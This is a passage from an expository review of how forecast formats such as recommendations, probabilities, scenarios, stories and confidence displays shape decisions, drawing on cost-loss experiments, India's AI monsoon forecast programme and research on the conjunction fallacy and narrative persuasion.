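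A player who knows only the 50% average should always pay when the cost is 25 and always take the risk when it is 75. These are the usual actions. The other action at each cost is exceptional, because it makes sense only when the forecast for that round justifies it. (Bolton and Katok use the terms "status quo" and "siren".) The table gives the share of rounds in which players took each type of action when it had the lower expected cost.

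| What players saw | Usual action, cost 75 | Usual action, cost 25 | Exceptional action, cost 75 | Exceptional action, cost 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forecast | 77% | 70% | 22% | 28% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 87% | 62% | 68% |
| Probability | 81% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Both | 83% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

Recommendations were better at keeping players to the usual action, by 5 percentage points in one version of the game and 9 in the other. Probabilities were better at moving them to the exceptional action, by 26 points in both versions. But the usual action was right far more often, in three-quarters of rounds if the probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, as the paper's benchmark figures imply. On that basis, players chose correctly in 80% to 83% of all rounds with either format and in 83% to 85% when given both, so the choice between odds and advice affected which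 mistakes they made much more than how many.

The advantage of recommendations is easier to explain than their disadvantage, since following advice takes less effort than comparing a probability with a threshold. Bolton and Katok first consider whether a dislike of risk explains the disadvantage, but this doesn't fit the results. It would lead players to reject advice to gamble, yet when the cost was 75 they gambled more readily on a recommendation than on a probability, because gambling was the usual action. They gambled less readily on a recommendation only when the cost was 25 and gambling was exceptional.

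False alarms are a better explanation. Bolton and Katok counted a forecast as a false alarm whenever the action it favoured turned out to be wrong, whether the forecast was a recommendation or a probability. Some players saw more false alarms than others by chance. In the paper's statistical model, each additional false alarm reduced the odds that a player would take the exceptional action when it was right, by about 5% for those who saw probabilities and about 9% for those who saw only recommendations. False alarms didn't make players less likely to take the usual action. Players who lose faith in a forecast do what they would have done without one, which for most is the usual action.

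With evenly spread probabilities, about 31 forecasts in 100 would fail in this way, and about 28 of those 31 would be forecasts that favoured the usual action. So players lost faith mostly because of routine forecasts, and this affected how they responded to the exceptional ones. False alarms explain only part of the effect, because in a fuller version of the model, players who had only recommendations were less inclined to take the exceptional action even after allowing for the false alarms they had seen.

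These results help explain the salting game. Recommendations did badly when the action was exceptional. Salting a road was exceptional if players thought it normal to leave roads untreated on a night with a forecast low of 35°F, and evacuating a town is even more exceptional.

In a second study with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them that the advice came from comparing the cost with the expected loss. This explanation slightly weakened the cry wolf effect but didn't clearly improve decisions. Adding the probability to the advice again led more players to take the exceptional action and fewer to take the usual one.

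Both studies treat minimizing expected cost as the rule and count any departure from it as a mistake, which is a little unfair to cautious players. When the cost was 75 and players could see the odds, the gambles they accepted carried a lower average risk than the rule would have allowed, though the difference was small and not always statistically clear. Some players were probably applying their own thresholds. A player who sees only "take the risk" can't do that, because whoever wrote the advice has already chosen the threshold.

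### Instructions and flags

Errors in a recommendation can also carry over directly into the decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in an early experiment with advice from a language model. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read descriptions of mental health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction about whom to send or a flag marking a risk of violence.

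Without advice, neither group's decisions varied with the man's race or religion. Both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men when the biased model gave instructions, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same model gave flags. Instructions therefore had a higher pass-through than flags, meaning that a larger share of the difference between two pieces of advice appeared in the final decisions.

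The clinicians' training didn't protect them, which suggests that expertise is no safeguard against a bad instruction. But the result doesn't show that flags are better in general, because people who can set aside a biased flag may also set aside an accurate one, and then the tool doesn't help. A flag also gives much less information than a probability, since it marks a call as risky without indicating how risky. The experiment shows that the same model output can change decisions in one form and not in another, even when the reader makes the final choice in both cases.

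### Why one recommendation cannot suit everyone

In the salting game and in Bolton and Katok's two versions, everyone who received a given recommendation faced the same costs, so the same advice could be right for all of them. Bolton and Katok mention in a footnote that costs may differ between users, but they set aside this problem, which is the main one for a public forecast.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that compares two sources of information about the same event. If anyone who has the first source could produce the second from it, by discarding detail or adding random noise, then every decision-maker can do at least as well on average with the first, whatever they stand to gain or lose. Conversely, if every possible decision-maker can do at least as well on average with the first source, then the second can be produced from it in this way.

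A recommendation contains less information than the probability it is based on. If the rule is to salt when the chance of freezing is at least 17%, anyone who knows the chance is 30% can work out that they should salt, but someone told only to salt can't work out the 30%. This explains the first half of the theorem. A person with the probability can't be worse off, because she can always work out the recommendation and follow it, and she can do something better if her circumstances are unusual.

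Aitken and colleagues build their framework for India's monsoon forecasts on this result. In their model, the forecaster knows more about the weather, and each farmer knows more about their own circumstances. They call a forecast useful if it leaves no farmer worse off on average and at least one better off. They prove that each farmer does at least as well with calibrated probabilities as with a yes-or-no message based on those probabilities.

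In an invented example, two farmers want to plant after the first showers, but there is a 30% chance that a dry spell will follow and kill the seedlings. Waiting for steadier rain would cost each of them 10,000 rupees in lost yield. The first farmer would lose 50,000 rupees if her crop failed, so she should wait if the chance of a dry spell is above 10,000/50,000, or 20%. The second has a pump that would save half of his crop, so he would lose 25,000 rupees and his threshold is 40%. At 30%, she should wait and he should plant.

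| Message, if both farmers act on it correctly | Her average cost | His average cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait" | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| "Plant now" | 15,000 | 7,500 | 22,500 |
| "30% chance of a damaging dry spell" | 10,000 | 7,500 | 17,500 |

Advice to wait costs him 2,500 rupees on average, and advice to plant now costs her 5,000. No single cut-off would suit them both. If a forecaster recommended waiting whenever the risk exceeded 20%, the advice would always be right for her but wrong for him whenever the risk was between 20% and 40%. Raising the cut-off to 40% would make the advice always right for him but wrong for her in that same range.

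Blackwell's theorem describes what people can do with information if they use it perfectly. Real people don't, so the table makes the odds look more useful than they are. In Bolton and Katok's game, players given probabilities took the usual action less often than players given recommendations. That couldn't have happened if every player had wanted the lowest average cost and had used the odds perfectly.

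Suppose each farmer in the example who sees "30%" has the same chance *e* of making the wrong choice. Her mistake costs 5,000 rupees and his costs 2,500, so the average total is 17,500 + 7,500*e*. This is lower than the 20,000 for "wait" as long as *e* is below one-third. Bolton and Katok's players, who were students with plenty of practice, chose wrongly in 6% to 22% of rounds when they saw probabilities. Farmers who receive a few text messages a year may do worse. If thresholds in a district were all close together, a much lower error rate would be enough to make a recommendation better than the odds. The case for odds is therefore strongest where people's circumstances vary widely and they understand the message, and a forecaster can check both.

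The framework's other condition is that a forecast must improve on what farmers already know. This matters most for farmers who replace their own beliefs with the forecast. The AI weather models did not meet this condition on their own when forecasting more than a week ahead.

### Monsoon odds for 38 million farmers

India's 2025 programme put the framework into practice. In May and June, the agriculture ministry texted farmers in 13 states, in five regional languages, with the odds of local monsoon onset up to four weeks ahead. Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises small farmers by phone, led the design and testing of the wording, partly through focus groups. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, whose researchers led the evaluation of the forecasting models, farmers liked to know the odds that a forecast would be correct.

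The season was a hard test for the forecasts. The monsoon reached the mainland on May 24, eight days early, which led many people to expect early rain everywhere. Five days later, it stalled for more than two weeks. The blended forecast predicted the pause and was about 20% more accurate than the historical averages by the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. But some messages went out too late. The programme covered 28 areas, each two degrees of latitude by two of longitude. In seven of them, the rains had begun, by the researchers' definition, before the first message was sent. Farmers in five others got a single forecast, one to three days late.

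PIB's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), a briefing from the Indian government's press office, reports that 31% to 52% of farmers in follow-up surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. Most of the changes concerned land preparation, sowing dates, and the choice of crops and inputs.

The surveys had no control group. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* reports samples of 4,050 farmers in Bihar and 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh, all from places where the ministry had sent forecasts. Farmers change their plans every year as the weather develops, and in 2025 the monsoon gave them an obvious reason to. A farmer who received a text about late rain, but delayed sowing because the sky stayed clear, could honestly tell an interviewer that he had acted on the forecast. People may also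 want to please an interviewer who asks whether a government service was useful. The 31% to 52% is best understood as the share who credited the forecast with a change, which could be well above the share who would have acted differently without it.

The economist Michael Kremer, who co-wrote the framework, has said that such forecasts probably generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government invests. He gave this figure before the researchers had surveyed farmers about the 2025 season, so it can't be based on what those farmers did.

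India has continued to forecast the monsoon with AI. Mukherjee's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes an official model that gives probabilities up to four weeks ahead in 16 states. Farmers in Telangana are to receive advisories based on it as texts, voice notes and images.

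### What a changed decision can show

Aitken and colleagues have another reason for judging a forecast by changed decisions rather than by harvests. If a trial took place in a year when the forecast gave an 80% chance of a regional flood and the flood didn't come, every farmer who took precautions would have spent money for nothing. An excellent forecast would then look harmful, however large the sample. Because all the farmers share the same weather, one season provides only one observation of it, and measuring the average benefit would require many seasons or regions.

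Counting changed decisions avoids this problem. Suppose the farmer with the pump had put the risk of a damaging dry spell at 50% and planned to wait. He receives the 30% forecast, believes it, and plants. He switches only because planting now looks cheaper to him, and since the forecast is calibrated, it is cheaper on average, so his switch is evidence that he gained. From this reasoning, Aitken and colleagues prove that, on average, at least as many farmers benefit from the forecasting scheme as change a decision in response to one forecast. An evaluator can therefore use the number of switches as a minimum for the number of beneficiaries, without knowing anything about farming.

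The proof depends on the farmer adopting the probability that the forecaster sent. A neighbour who also has a pump might put the risk at 25% and plan to plant. If he reads "30% chance of a damaging dry spell" as a warning that the crop will fail, and waits, his average cost rises from 7,500 rupees to 10,000. A survey would record one changed decision for each farmer, although the forecast helped the first and harmed the neighbour. If most farmers misread the message like this, every change could be a loss, and the number of changed decisions would no longer be a minimum for the number of farmers helped.

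A change in the threshold causes a similar difficulty. A farmer may understand that the risk is 30% and still wait because a text from the ministry feels like an instruction. The theorem takes each farmer's preferences as fixed, so it can't be used to classify this change as a gain or a loss.

Aitken and colleagues make their claim on the condition that people understand the forecast correctly, and they call for careful testing of the wording. The claim is sound with that condition, but understanding can differ between presentations. If one wording led 50% of farmers to change their plans and another led 30%, those figures alone wouldn't show which wording was better, because the first might be clearer or just more alarming.

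A stronger test compares farmers with and without a forecast and asks what each of them believes. Burlig and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial in about 250 villages in Telangana for *The Value of Forecasts*. The forecast predicts the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead. It was right about 73% of the time when tested on the past fifty years, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty. Farmers who got worse news than they had expected planted less land, and those who got better news spent more on inputs. Confused or frightened farmers would be unlikely to cut back after bad news and spend more after good news, so this pattern is much better evidence that farmers understood the forecast than a count of how many changed their plans.

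The 2025 programme includes one randomised comparison, in Odisha. The state government chose 57 administrative blocks at random to receive recorded voice calls with the forecast between May 22 and June 16. Farmers in about 60 other blocks received only the ministry's texts. Interviewers surveyed 1,007 farmers in the blocks with calls and 1,051 in the other blocks. As Harigaya (2025) explains in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, both groups were sent forecasts, so the trial can measure only what the calls added, not the value of having a forecast at all.

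The trial's main outcomes include crop choice, planting dates and crop damage. The researchers registered them in October 2025, two months after the first survey began, so the registration protects less than usual against picking favourable results. A March 2026 update in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) moved the end date to June 30, 2026 and added a second round of questions about yields, spending and migration. Neither PxD's registry nor the AEA's gives any results.

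The researchers also planned to measure how well farmers understood the probabilities, as a secondary outcome. If the calls improved understanding and also led more farmers to change their plans, Aitken and colleagues could reasonably count those changes as benefits. If more farmers changed their plans without understanding the probabilities any better, they may have treated the recorded voice from the state government more like a recommendation.

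## Do scenarios and stories prompt action more than probabilities?

A forecaster can also use a scenario narrative, a causal story of how an outcome might come about. An example is "The rain stops at dusk, the clouds clear, the wet road loses its heat to the open sky, and by four in the morning there is ice on the bridge." This story is less probable than a freeze of any kind, because the road could also freeze with a cold front or a snow shower. But the story may sound more likely, and a road manager who can picture the ice may be quicker to send out trucks to treat the road.

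### Why detail makes an outcome seem likelier

For any two events A and B,

*P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(B),

because B happens every time that A and B both happen. Adding a detail to a forecast can therefore lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Judging the detailed version likelier is called the conjunction fallacy.

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who named the fallacy, published a test of it on 115 professional forecasters attending a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. A second question, about oil, had the same structure,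 and Canadian students answered a similar one about a flood. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high estimates).

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
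| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

In each row, the group that judged the more detailed and less probable event gave the higher estimate. Differences this small can matter when protection is cheap. Suppose an exporter could insure a Moscow contract against a break in relations for 0.3% of its value. Under the cost-loss rule, an exporter who estimated a 0.14% chance of a break would not buy the insurance, but one who estimated a 0.47% chance of an invasion and a break would.

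The effect seems to depend on a causal link between the details. In another problem, 58% of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the age described a second, unrelated man. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about Mr P., a secretive importer under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by probability. Only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above "is a drug addict", but 50% did when the first finding included a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police.

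Tversky and Kahneman's explanation starts from the two numbers that make up the probability of a scenario:

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A).

If an invasion of Poland had a 1% chance, and 40% of such invasions would lead to a break in relations, the chance of both happening would be 0.4%. People find it more natural to think about the 40%, which is how likely the cause is to produce the effect. They then don't lower their estimate enough to account for how unlikely the cause is.

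The Istanbul result has another possible explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody individually broke the rule. Forecasters who had not thought of an invasion may have learned something useful from the mention of Poland, and could reasonably have raised their estimate of a break. If so, the forecasters who saw the short question made the mistake, by failing to imagine how a break might happen, and the scenario partly corrected it. The figures can't rule this out, since nobody knows the true probabilities.

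That defence is weaker for other experiments, in which the same people compared both events. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results for Björn Borg if he reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. People also make this error when betting money. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the start. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it can win only when the shorter one also wins. The shorter sequence has about a 12.5% chance of appearing and the longer one about 8%. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one.

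The die experiment shows that an attractive detail can lead people to make a worse choice as well as a worse estimate. But the detail in that experiment was a pattern of colours, while a forecast's appeal usually comes from its plot.

### Imagining an outcome and acting on it

The best-known field evidence that a scenario changes behaviour comes from a 1982 paper by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, subtitled *Does Imagining Make It So?* It describes visits to homes in Tempe, Arizona, when cable television was new there. Some householders heard a plain description of cable's benefits, such as saving the cost of a babysitter and petrol by spending an evening at home. Others were asked to imagine enjoying the same benefits. When the cable company later offered the service, 47% of those asked to imagine the benefits subscribed, compared with 19.5% of those who only heard the description.

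This is a very large effect for a few changed sentences, and the outcome was a real purchase some weeks later. But the study was small, and the imagining script also addressed the listener as "you" throughout and required more effort from them, either of which could have helped to sell the service. Cable was also a pleasant thing to imagine. Householders who pictured evenings at home may have come to value it more without changing their minds about any probability, so the result doesn't show that a story about an uncertain danger would have the same effect.

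Imagining an event can also change how likely people think it is. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the coming presidential election thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Gregory and colleagues found similar changes when students imagined being arrested or winning a contest. The usual explanation is that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind. In support of this, Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it. A scenario that readers struggle to follow could therefore make them less worried than no scenario at all.

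The cable experiment doesn't seem to have had a direct replication, and a recent attempt to replicate a related finding failed. Therapists sometimes ask people with social anxiety to imagine a feared situation and then change how it goes. An earlier study found that this made people more willing to try the situation in real life. FORRT's *Future-oriented imagery rescripting facilitates conducting behavioral experiments in social anxiety*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Endhoven and colleagues could not reproduce the finding in a two-day experiment in 2026. That experiment tested a therapeutic exercise on anxious people, so it is weak evidence about selling cable, but it makes it harder to assume that picturing an action generally leads people to take it. The 28-point gap in Tempe is probably a poor guide to the effect a scenario would have elsewhere.

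### Stories against statistics

A much larger literature compares anecdotes with statistics, usually in messages about health. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that the more persuasive form depended on how emotionally engaged people were. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, or when the issue concerned health or affected the reader personally. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, or when the issue lay outside health or affected other people.

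On that evidence, a story might work better for a householder deciding whether to flee a flood, and a number for an official deciding whether to salt someone else's road. Many forecasts fall in between. A late monsoon is a severe and personal threat to a farmer but isn't a health issue, so some of the conditions favor a story and others favor a number.

Three of the same researchers had already looked for the reason in *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014). In one of its four experiments, 293 people chose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. One policy had better customer satisfaction ratings, and a colleague's personal experience favoured the other. The researchers made the choice seem more important to some participants, either by making them feel vulnerable or by another method. Participants who were made to feel vulnerable relied more on the colleague's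 story, while the other method led people to rely on it less. A second experiment traced the effect to emotional engagement.

A sense of danger shouldn't have this effect, because the better insurance policy remains better however likely the traveller is to crash. The finding suggests that people may pay least attention to a forecast's numbers when a warning has frightened them, which is also when a wrong decision tends to do serious harm.

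Most of these studies measured opinions or intentions, which stories and statistics may affect differently. In a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what they intended to do. We would expect this pattern if stories worked partly by lowering people's threshold for acting. The evidence is only suggestive, because the results for beliefs, attitudes and intentions came from different studies.

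Research on environmental messages shows a similar pattern for intentions but not for beliefs. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), another meta-analysis, found that narratives raised both people's perception of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances. Narratives may therefore raise intentions by making the risk seem higher, without changing how much risk people need to see before they act. People can also say they will buy flood insurance without spending anything, so these results are weaker evidence about action than a single large, replicated field study of real purchases would be.

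People also remember stories for longer, which matters when they act some time after reading a forecast. In *Stories, statistics, and memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) gave people information about products, either as a statistic summarising many reviews or as a story about one review. They asked for people's beliefs immediately and again a day later. The statistic's effect on beliefs had faded by 73%, compared with 32% for the story's.

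Suppose the road manager thinks a freeze has a 10% chance, and a forecast for the following night raises her estimate to 20%. If her memory followed those averages, her estimate a day later would be 12.7% if the forecast was a statistic and 16.8% if it was a story. Her threshold is 16.7%, so she would salt the road only if she had heard the story, even though both had initially raised her estimate by the same amount. A fresh forecast on the second day would solve this problem more safely than a story, because she might also remember the story on nights when it no longer applied.

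An anecdote reports what happened to one person, whereas a scenario describes what might happen. Readers may find an invented future easier to dismiss than a real person's experience. The findings on memory and emotion probably apply to scenarios too, but the effects may differ in size.

### When there are no good probabilities

The experiments described so far test stories as an alternative to probabilities. Some researchers argue that no probabilities are available for many important decisions, and that people need a story to act at all. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023) sets out the fullest version of this view.

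They start with a burglar outside a house. In standard decision theory, he estimates a 20% chance of being caught, values being caught at −8 and getting away at +3, and works out an average of

0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = +0.8.

Since this is above zero, he breaks in. With these values, he should break in whenever the chance of being caught is below 3/11, or about 27%. Johnson and colleagues ask where he could have got such numbers. He doesn't know who is at home or what the police are doing, and he has no common scale for weighing prison against guilt. They call a situation radically uncertain when people cannot list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities. For example, a mutating virus can make past data useless, and the course of a war may depend on one leader's decision.

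According to the theory, a person in this position first adopts a narrative that seems to explain the facts. The burglar might decide that the dark windows mean the owners are on holiday. He then uses this story to imagine what would happen if he broke in, and his feelings about that outcome determine whether he does. People also share stories, which lets groups agree on a course of action and persuade others to join. When the chief executive of a toaster company considers selling blenders, the future that seems right to her may depend on whether she believes her firm is complacent or innovative. In an earlier account of the theory, *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, Tuckett and Nikolic (2017) emphasise that such a narrative lets people feel convinced enough to act.

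This is a plausible description of how people make big decisions. Few couples, for example, decide whether to divorce by calculating expected value. It also suggests why a percentage might not move anyone to act, since a person who hears "30%" without an explanation may not be able to imagine what they would do about it.

The claim that probabilities are unavailable is harder to accept in general. People regularly put numbers on questions that depend on a leader's decision, such as whether one country will invade another, and researchers can score those numbers over many questions. Friedman and colleagues, for example, were able to measure the accuracy of officials' estimates about 35 world events. The burglar's choice also implies a probability, even if he never names one, because breaking in makes sense only if he thinks the risk is below 27%. The theory fits better when nobody can list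 the possible outcomes. John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Johnson and colleagues quote, give the example of predicting the wheel before anyone had thought of one.

*Narratives, probabilities, and the currency of thought* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023) replies to the many published commentaries on the theory. It covers thirteen objections and reports that most commentators accepted the importance of narratives but agreed on little about radical uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues accept that probabilities suit gambles with known odds. Forecasts of the monsoon's start or of overnight ice are much closer to that case, since the forecaster can check them against years of weather. There is no comparable record for checking a tool's predictions of how a new technology will affect an industry.

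A story may convince a hesitant manager to act even when it is wrong. The same features that make a narrative feel true, such as a clear cause and an outcome that follows naturally from it, misled the forecasters in Istanbul.

### Climate storylines

Climate scientists have developed a more disciplined kind of scenario. They usually run many climate models and treat the spread of the results as a range of likely futures. But Shepherd (2017), in *Communicating uncertainty in circulation aspects of climate change*, argues that there is no obvious basis for treating a collection of models as a probability distribution. For changes that depend on atmospheric circulation, such as shifts in storm paths, the method also tends to produce wide ranges and low confidence, which give planners little to act on.

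In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) propose describing a physically consistent sequence of events, such as a past storm and the flood it would cause in a warmer climate. Scientists assess whether the sequence is plausible and what would drive it, but deliberately do not give it a probability in advance. Shepherd and colleagues give four reasons for this approach. People respond to events more readily than to probabilities. A planner can start from a weak point, such as a hospital's only access road, and work backwards to the weather that would cut it off. Scientists can separate the uncertainties they understand well from those they understand less well. Storylines also explore the limits of what is plausible, which they see as a protection against false precision and surprise. In *Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines*, Baldissera Pacchetti,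 Coulter and colleagues (2024) say climate researchers increasingly recognise the approach as a way to produce and communicate information for decisions.

A storyline mainly describes the loss and leaves out the probability. Suppose a town can build a flood wall for £1 million and believes a severe flood would cost £8 million. Under the cost-loss rule, it should build the wall if the probability of a flood is above 12.5%. If a storyline shows that the flood would also cut off the hospital and the power station, raising the total loss to £20 million, the threshold falls to 5%. The town is now more willing to act, though it is no more averse to risk and thinks a flood no more likely. A scenario can legitimately change a decision in this way, by giving information about the loss that a probability alone does not contain.

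The town still needs some idea of whether the chance is above 5%. If the scientists leave out the number to avoid false precision, the councillors will make their own estimate after reading a vivid and coherent account of the flood, and that estimate may be falsely precise. Even if the scientists have no reliable number, they can often say whether a chance is nearer 1% or 20%, which would be enough for this town.

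### Showing the story and the probability together

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. They warned particularly about plans. A plan that needs ten independent steps to go right, each with a 95% chance, succeeds only about 60% of the time. A story in which it succeeds is still easy to tell because each step is likely, while no single story covers all the ways it could fail.

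They also found that small changes to a question prevented many errors. In one version of the heart attack problem, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were both over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher than the first for 65% of students.

| How students answered | Share who made the error |
| --- | --- |
| In percentages | 65% |
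| In percentages, after estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 25% |
| As a number out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that frequencies could make the conjunction fallacy and several other biases disappear. Collins reviews the dispute, with sympathy for both sides, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In this table, frequencies removed most of the errors but not all. Using frequencies may also have a drawback, given how they affected the clinicians' decisions about Mr Jones.

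Stories can still influence people who are also given a probability. In the survey by Monahan and colleagues, vivid descriptions of violence made some clinicians more cautious even though they also had the patient's estimated risk. In a 2005 study by Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel, participants imagined having angina and chose between bypass surgery, which worked for 75% of patients, and a less invasive procedure, which worked for 50%. All of them saw these rates, together with short accounts by patients. Fewer people chose surgery when the accounts under-represented its success, but a diagram of the success rates and a short quiz about them greatly weakened this effect. Apparently, people sometimes need more than a figure in the text to keep a probability in mind while they read a story.

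The probability shown with a story also matters. Suppose the road has a 20% chance of freezing tonight, made up of a 12% chance of freezing under clear skies and an 8% chance of freezing in a cold front. If a forecaster tells the clear-sky story and correctly labels it "12%", a cost-minimising manager would leave the road untreated, because 12% is below her threshold of 16.7%. She needs to know the chance of a freeze from any cause, so the display should give the 20% first and present the story as one way the road could freeze.

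Telling several stories is a partial remedy. Hirt and Markman showed in 1995 that people who explain how an event could turn out one way are less biased towards that result if they also explain an alternative. But considering more scenarios can inflate their combined probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes experts who worked through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada and then gave its possible futures probabilities that added up to well over 100%, because each scenario had become more credible without making the others less so. A tool can prevent this by doing the allocation itself and dividing a fixed 100% among the scenarios.

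### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can write such stories in seconds and set them on the reader's street. It can write them equally well for opposite outcomes, so a fluent scenario is very weak evidence that its outcome is likely. The same applies to shorter explanations, such as an AI adviser's reasons for suggesting a portfolio.

One large experiment suggests that language models persuade people more with facts than with stories. Hackenburg and colleagues, in a paper published in *Science* in December 2025, had chatbots try to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults. Models told to fill their messages with facts and evidence changed opinions more than those told to use other techniques, including storytelling. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a chatbot message full of factual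 claims can mislead people, as a story can.

That experiment measured agreement with a political statement. Freling and colleagues' conditions would favour statistics there, since most policy questions are neither personal nor immediately threatening. The result may not hold for a warning about the reader's own home. It also concerns belief, not behaviour. If Zebregs and colleagues are right that stories work better on intentions than on attitudes, a model's story could change opinions less than statistics do and still lead more people to act.

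The useful comparison for a forecasting tool is between readers who see only a calibrated probability and readers who also see a scenario that the model has written around it. Suppose the forecast is a 10% chance of a freeze, and adding the story leads more managers to salt the road. If they now believe the chance is 20%, the story has made their estimate less accurate than the forecast, and each of them spends an average of $400 more than necessary. If they still believe it is 10%, the story has lowered the probability at which they are willing to salt. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the story gave them accurate information about what a frozen road would cost.

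## What do confidence displays do to decisions?

A confidence display is any sign of how sure a system is of its forecast, such as a percentage, a range, a hedging phrase, a highlight or a chart. People may respond to the display as well as to the forecast, and they can easily misunderstand what it refers to.

For example, a road manager asks a chatbot for tonight's low, and it answers "35°F" with three other figures. The first is the chance of an event, in this case a 20% chance of freezing. The second is a range around the estimate, with about a 75% chance that the low will be between 31°F and 39°F. The third is a confidence score of 90%, the system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right, which here means the chance that it looked up the right town. The first two figures describe the same forecast if its errors follow a bell curve, but the manager can compare only the 20% directly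 with her 16.7% threshold for salting. If she mistook the 90% for the chance that the road stays above freezing, she would infer a 10% chance of ice and leave the road unsalted.

When the answer is a plain yes or no, a confidence score implies how likely the event is. "No freeze tonight, 80% confident" leaves a 20% chance of a freeze, so the cost-loss rule favours salting even though the answer is probably right.

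### Ranges around an estimate

Advisers often give a forecast without a range because they expect to lose influence if they seem unsure. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, found little support for this fear in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Ten of the studies concerned American sport. In one design, people predicted the total points scored in a football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Half of them also learned that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Everyone then chose whether their own guess or the model's would determine their bonus.

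In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on whether the advice was good or poor, whether the range was wide or narrow, or whether people knew the adviser's record.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. An adviser who admits that the future is uncertain may seem more credible, and a range lets people check their own guess. Someone who predicted 70 points can see from the range that this is unlikely according to the model. Both reasons concern the weight people give the forecaster, and the second is a sensible use of the information. But the researchers took their ranges from real data, so the studies give no reason to think that an arbitrary range would have the same effect. They also asked people only whether to adopt a best guess, which was the same with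 or without the range. The road manager has to use the range itself, because her decision depends on how much of it lies at or below 32°F.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and how many will be absent. Only 16 hospital staff took part, including 12 whose jobs included planning shifts. Each participant used the forecasts with and without shaded bands showing 95% ranges. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 on a seven-point scale without the bands and 3.94 with them. A third version added a comparison of past forecasts with what had happened. Confidence with that version averaged 4.44, which was not reliably different from either of the others.

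The staff picked out the days that needed a staffing change almost perfectly with or without the bands, perhaps because the interface highlighted those days. They did much worse at identifying the days with the most and least certain forecasts, averaging 0.38 and 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The bands made people less confident, perhaps because they couldn't read the chart, but didn't detectably change the quality of their decisions. A real effect on decisions could have gone unnoticed in such a small study.

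### Several forecasts at once

Weather apps often disagree. If three of them give the road manager a 5%, a 10% and a 25% chance of a freeze, she has to deal with uncertainty about which forecast to believe as well as the uncertainty within each one. Their average is 13.3%, which favours leaving the road. A manager who prepares for the worst forecast should salt. Decision theorists also describe a compromise, in which she gives the worst forecast a weight *h* and the best forecast the rest. She then salts if

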